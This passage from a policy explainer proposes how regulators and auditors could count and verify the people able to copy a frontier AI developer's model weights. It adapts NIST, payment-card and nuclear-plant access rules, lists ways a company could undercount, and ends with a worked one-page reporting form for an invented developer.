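The NIST counts are the easiest to reproduce, but an auditor could confirm either 60 or 210 with equal confidence. The job test needs the most work. For group E, the auditor might write a harmless program that tries to copy a dummy file, the same size as the weights, off a machine where the weights are loaded. If the copy gets out, all 250 researchers stay on the list.

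An auditor would need to run the same trial before accepting the lower count of 325. NIST warns that hiding one kind of data inside another can make flow controls less effective. A researcher might hide pieces of the weights in what look like ordinary test results, so an auditor who tried only an obvious download wouldn't learn much.

#### Searching for people missing from the list

Comparing accounts with signed approvals can find people who have access without permission, but it can't find people whose route to the weights isn't in the records. One way to look for those people is to take a random sample of the 2,000 employees who supposedly have no access and check what each could reach.

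Suppose the auditor checks 300 of them and finds that none has a route to the weights. If the developer had wrongly left out a group of 40, the sample would almost certainly have included at least one person from that group. But if it had left out 18 people, the sample would miss all of them about one time in twenty. Sampling is therefore a good way to check whether the developer has forgotten a whole team, but it can't reliably confirm that the total is exactly 575.

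The PCI Security Standards Council requires assessors to choose different samples for each assessment, because checking the same items every year could miss problems elsewhere. Permissions don't need sampling, because a program can compare every account with every approval. That leaves the auditor more time for code, keys and physical access.

The Council also advises companies that the staff who administer access should not also run the audit functions. Otherwise, the invented company's 40 permission administrators could give somebody access, delete the record and then hand the auditor a list that omits that person.

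#### Counting the cloud provider's staff

The developer may not know who the 25 engineers in group H are, and the provider may have other customers who want the same information. Payment companies have two ways to handle this. A provider can undergo its own annual assessment and give customers the evidence, or it can take part in assessments whenever customers ask. If the provider uses an annual assessment, each customer still has to check that the assessment covered the service they use.

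Nuclear plants can also share audits of their contractors or accept another plant's audit. Under the rules on eCFR, each plant must look for anything the shared audit left out and make sure someone audits it. Several AI developers could do the same with a cloud provider. The audit would have to list the engineers separately for each developer's machines, because a total for the provider's whole business couldn't be used to count group H.

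Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to document how its models would meet its security standard in other companies' environments. It also called for plans for independent checks and a sampling-based audit of its controls. Those documents could help an auditor test the figure of 437, but the policy didn't call for that figure.

### How a company could lower its number

Renaming accounts is the simplest trick, but it works on only one of the counts. Several others would work more widely.

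**Choosing a quiet moment.** Temporary sessions improve security, and the PCI Security Standards Council recommends considering them for privileged accounts. But if group E used them, a count of current access at 3 a.m. on a Sunday might include only six of its 250 researchers. To prevent this, the count could include everyone who can request access, and a regulator could choose the date after the reporting period ends, which would require the company to save its list every day.

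If the developer moved its 12 storage administrators to a contractor and they kept doing the same work, a count of employees would fall by 12. The payment-card standard's definition of "personnel" includes contractors, consultants and temporary staff who can affect the data's security. Similar wording for weights would keep the 12 in the count, but it should also explicitly mention the provider's engineers.

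The developer might define the weights narrowly, as only the full, original file. If the 250 researchers in group E normally used a compressed copy that worked almost as well, the developer could remove them all from the vital-area list. The list would show 187 people, the same number as if the developer had built a secure interface. An auditor could catch this by asking what each copy can do, whatever the developer calls it.

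The developer could close the 250 researchers' accounts on the machines and let them send instructions to an AI agent that writes and runs the code. The number of people who can log in would again fall to 187, but a researcher might still be able to tell the agent to copy the weights. The nuclear rule covers somebody who could direct another "individual" to help with a theft, and an AI agent may not count as an individual. A rule for weights should explicitly cover people who can direct software to copy them.

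**Cutting security staff.** Dismissing half the guards would reduce the job count from 575 to 545 but probably make theft easier, which is a problem with publishing only a total. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic expected its security standard to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. Hiring more people to meet such a target could raise a company's job count, because many of them could change permissions or security procedures. Reporting guards and administrators separately from researchers would show why the total changed.

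A company can also make mistakes that look like deliberate undercounting. It may forget to include a research cluster, or remove a researcher's login but leave their remote access in place. An auditor who finds an omission should record how many people it left out and why, even if there is no sign that the company intended it.

### A one-page reporting form

The form below combines parts of all these definitions. It separates people by what they could do, whether or not the company calls them privileged. Each person appears only once in lines 4 to 11, on the first line that applies. The entries are for the invented developer in its original state, with a few more invented details.

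| Line | What the developer reports | Entry | Main source of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Date of the count, chosen by the regulator afterwards | March 17 | Clearance reports |
| 2 | Covered models, including internal and retired ones | 1 | Delaney and colleagues |
| 3 | Places that hold usable weights, including compressed and partial copies | 4 | PCI DSS |
| 4 | People who administer weight storage | 12 | NIST |
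| 5 | Other people who can read the weights | 150 | Delaney and colleagues |
| 6 | People who can run or direct code that could copy the weights | 250 | Nuclear job test |
| 7 | People who control the host machines | 25 | PCI DSS |
| | **Could copy the weights alone (lines 4–7)** | **437** | |
| 8 | People who hold encryption keys | 8 | NIST |
| 9 | People who can change permissions | 40 | NIST |
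| 10 | Managers who can direct transfers or alter security procedures | 30 | Nuclear job test |
| 11 | Guards | 60 | Nuclear job test |
| | **Could help somebody else copy them (lines 8–11)** | **138** | |
| | **Total** | **575** | |
| 12 | People in the total who work for other companies | 25 | PCI DSS |
| 13 | People outside the total who can request access | 0 | Anthropic |
| 14 | People who can use the model but not copy it | 2,000 | Delaney and colleagues |
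| 15 | Software accounts that can reach the weights, including AI agents | 6 | PCI DSS |
| 16 | Highest daily total since the last form | 583 | Payment and nuclear reviews |
| 17 | Days since managers last approved the access lists | 12 | Vital-area lists |
| 18 | People the auditor added to the company's own count | 3 | GAO's clearance audit |

A responsible official would sign the form, and the auditor would state which lines the evidence supports. The developer would attach a short note on any definition it had changed since the last form.

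A reader could rebuild the other counts from the form. Lines 4, 8 and 9 give the narrow NIST count of 60, and adding line 5 gives 210. Lines 4 to 9 give the PCI-style count of 485. The regulator could therefore collect the figures without first choosing a single total, and could compare two companies that preferred different definitions.

If the developer put group E behind the interface, line 6 would fall from 250 to zero and line 14 would rise from 2,000 to 2,250. The total would fall to 325. If it only renamed the readers' accounts, none of the lines would change. If it replaced standing access with temporary sessions, researchers who could open a session without anyone's approval would stay on line 6, while those who needed approval would move to line 13. The form would show that the company had added a check and that those researchers could still get access if approved.

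Some lines still need judgement, because two developers might disagree about whether a particular engineer could copy the weights alone or would need help. A regulator should therefore publish worked examples for common jobs and specify how long a theft can take and still count.

The form contains no names, but the developer would keep a list of the people counted, with each person's line, employer and reason for access, for the auditor to inspect. The power-plant rule has a useful standard for such records, allowing companies to archive them electronically if the system prevents anyone from altering them after storage and can reproduce the originals. Applying that standard to the daily access lists would let an auditor check the March 17 figure months later, even if half the researchers had since changed jobs.

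Developers could submit the form every three months and again after a major change. The payment-card standard's examples of possible significant changes include new equipment in the protected environment, a change in where data goes, and a change of outside provider. For weights, opening a new cluster or signing with another cloud company would be a good reason to count again. The regulator would receive the whole form, while the public version might contain only the three totals and their definitions.
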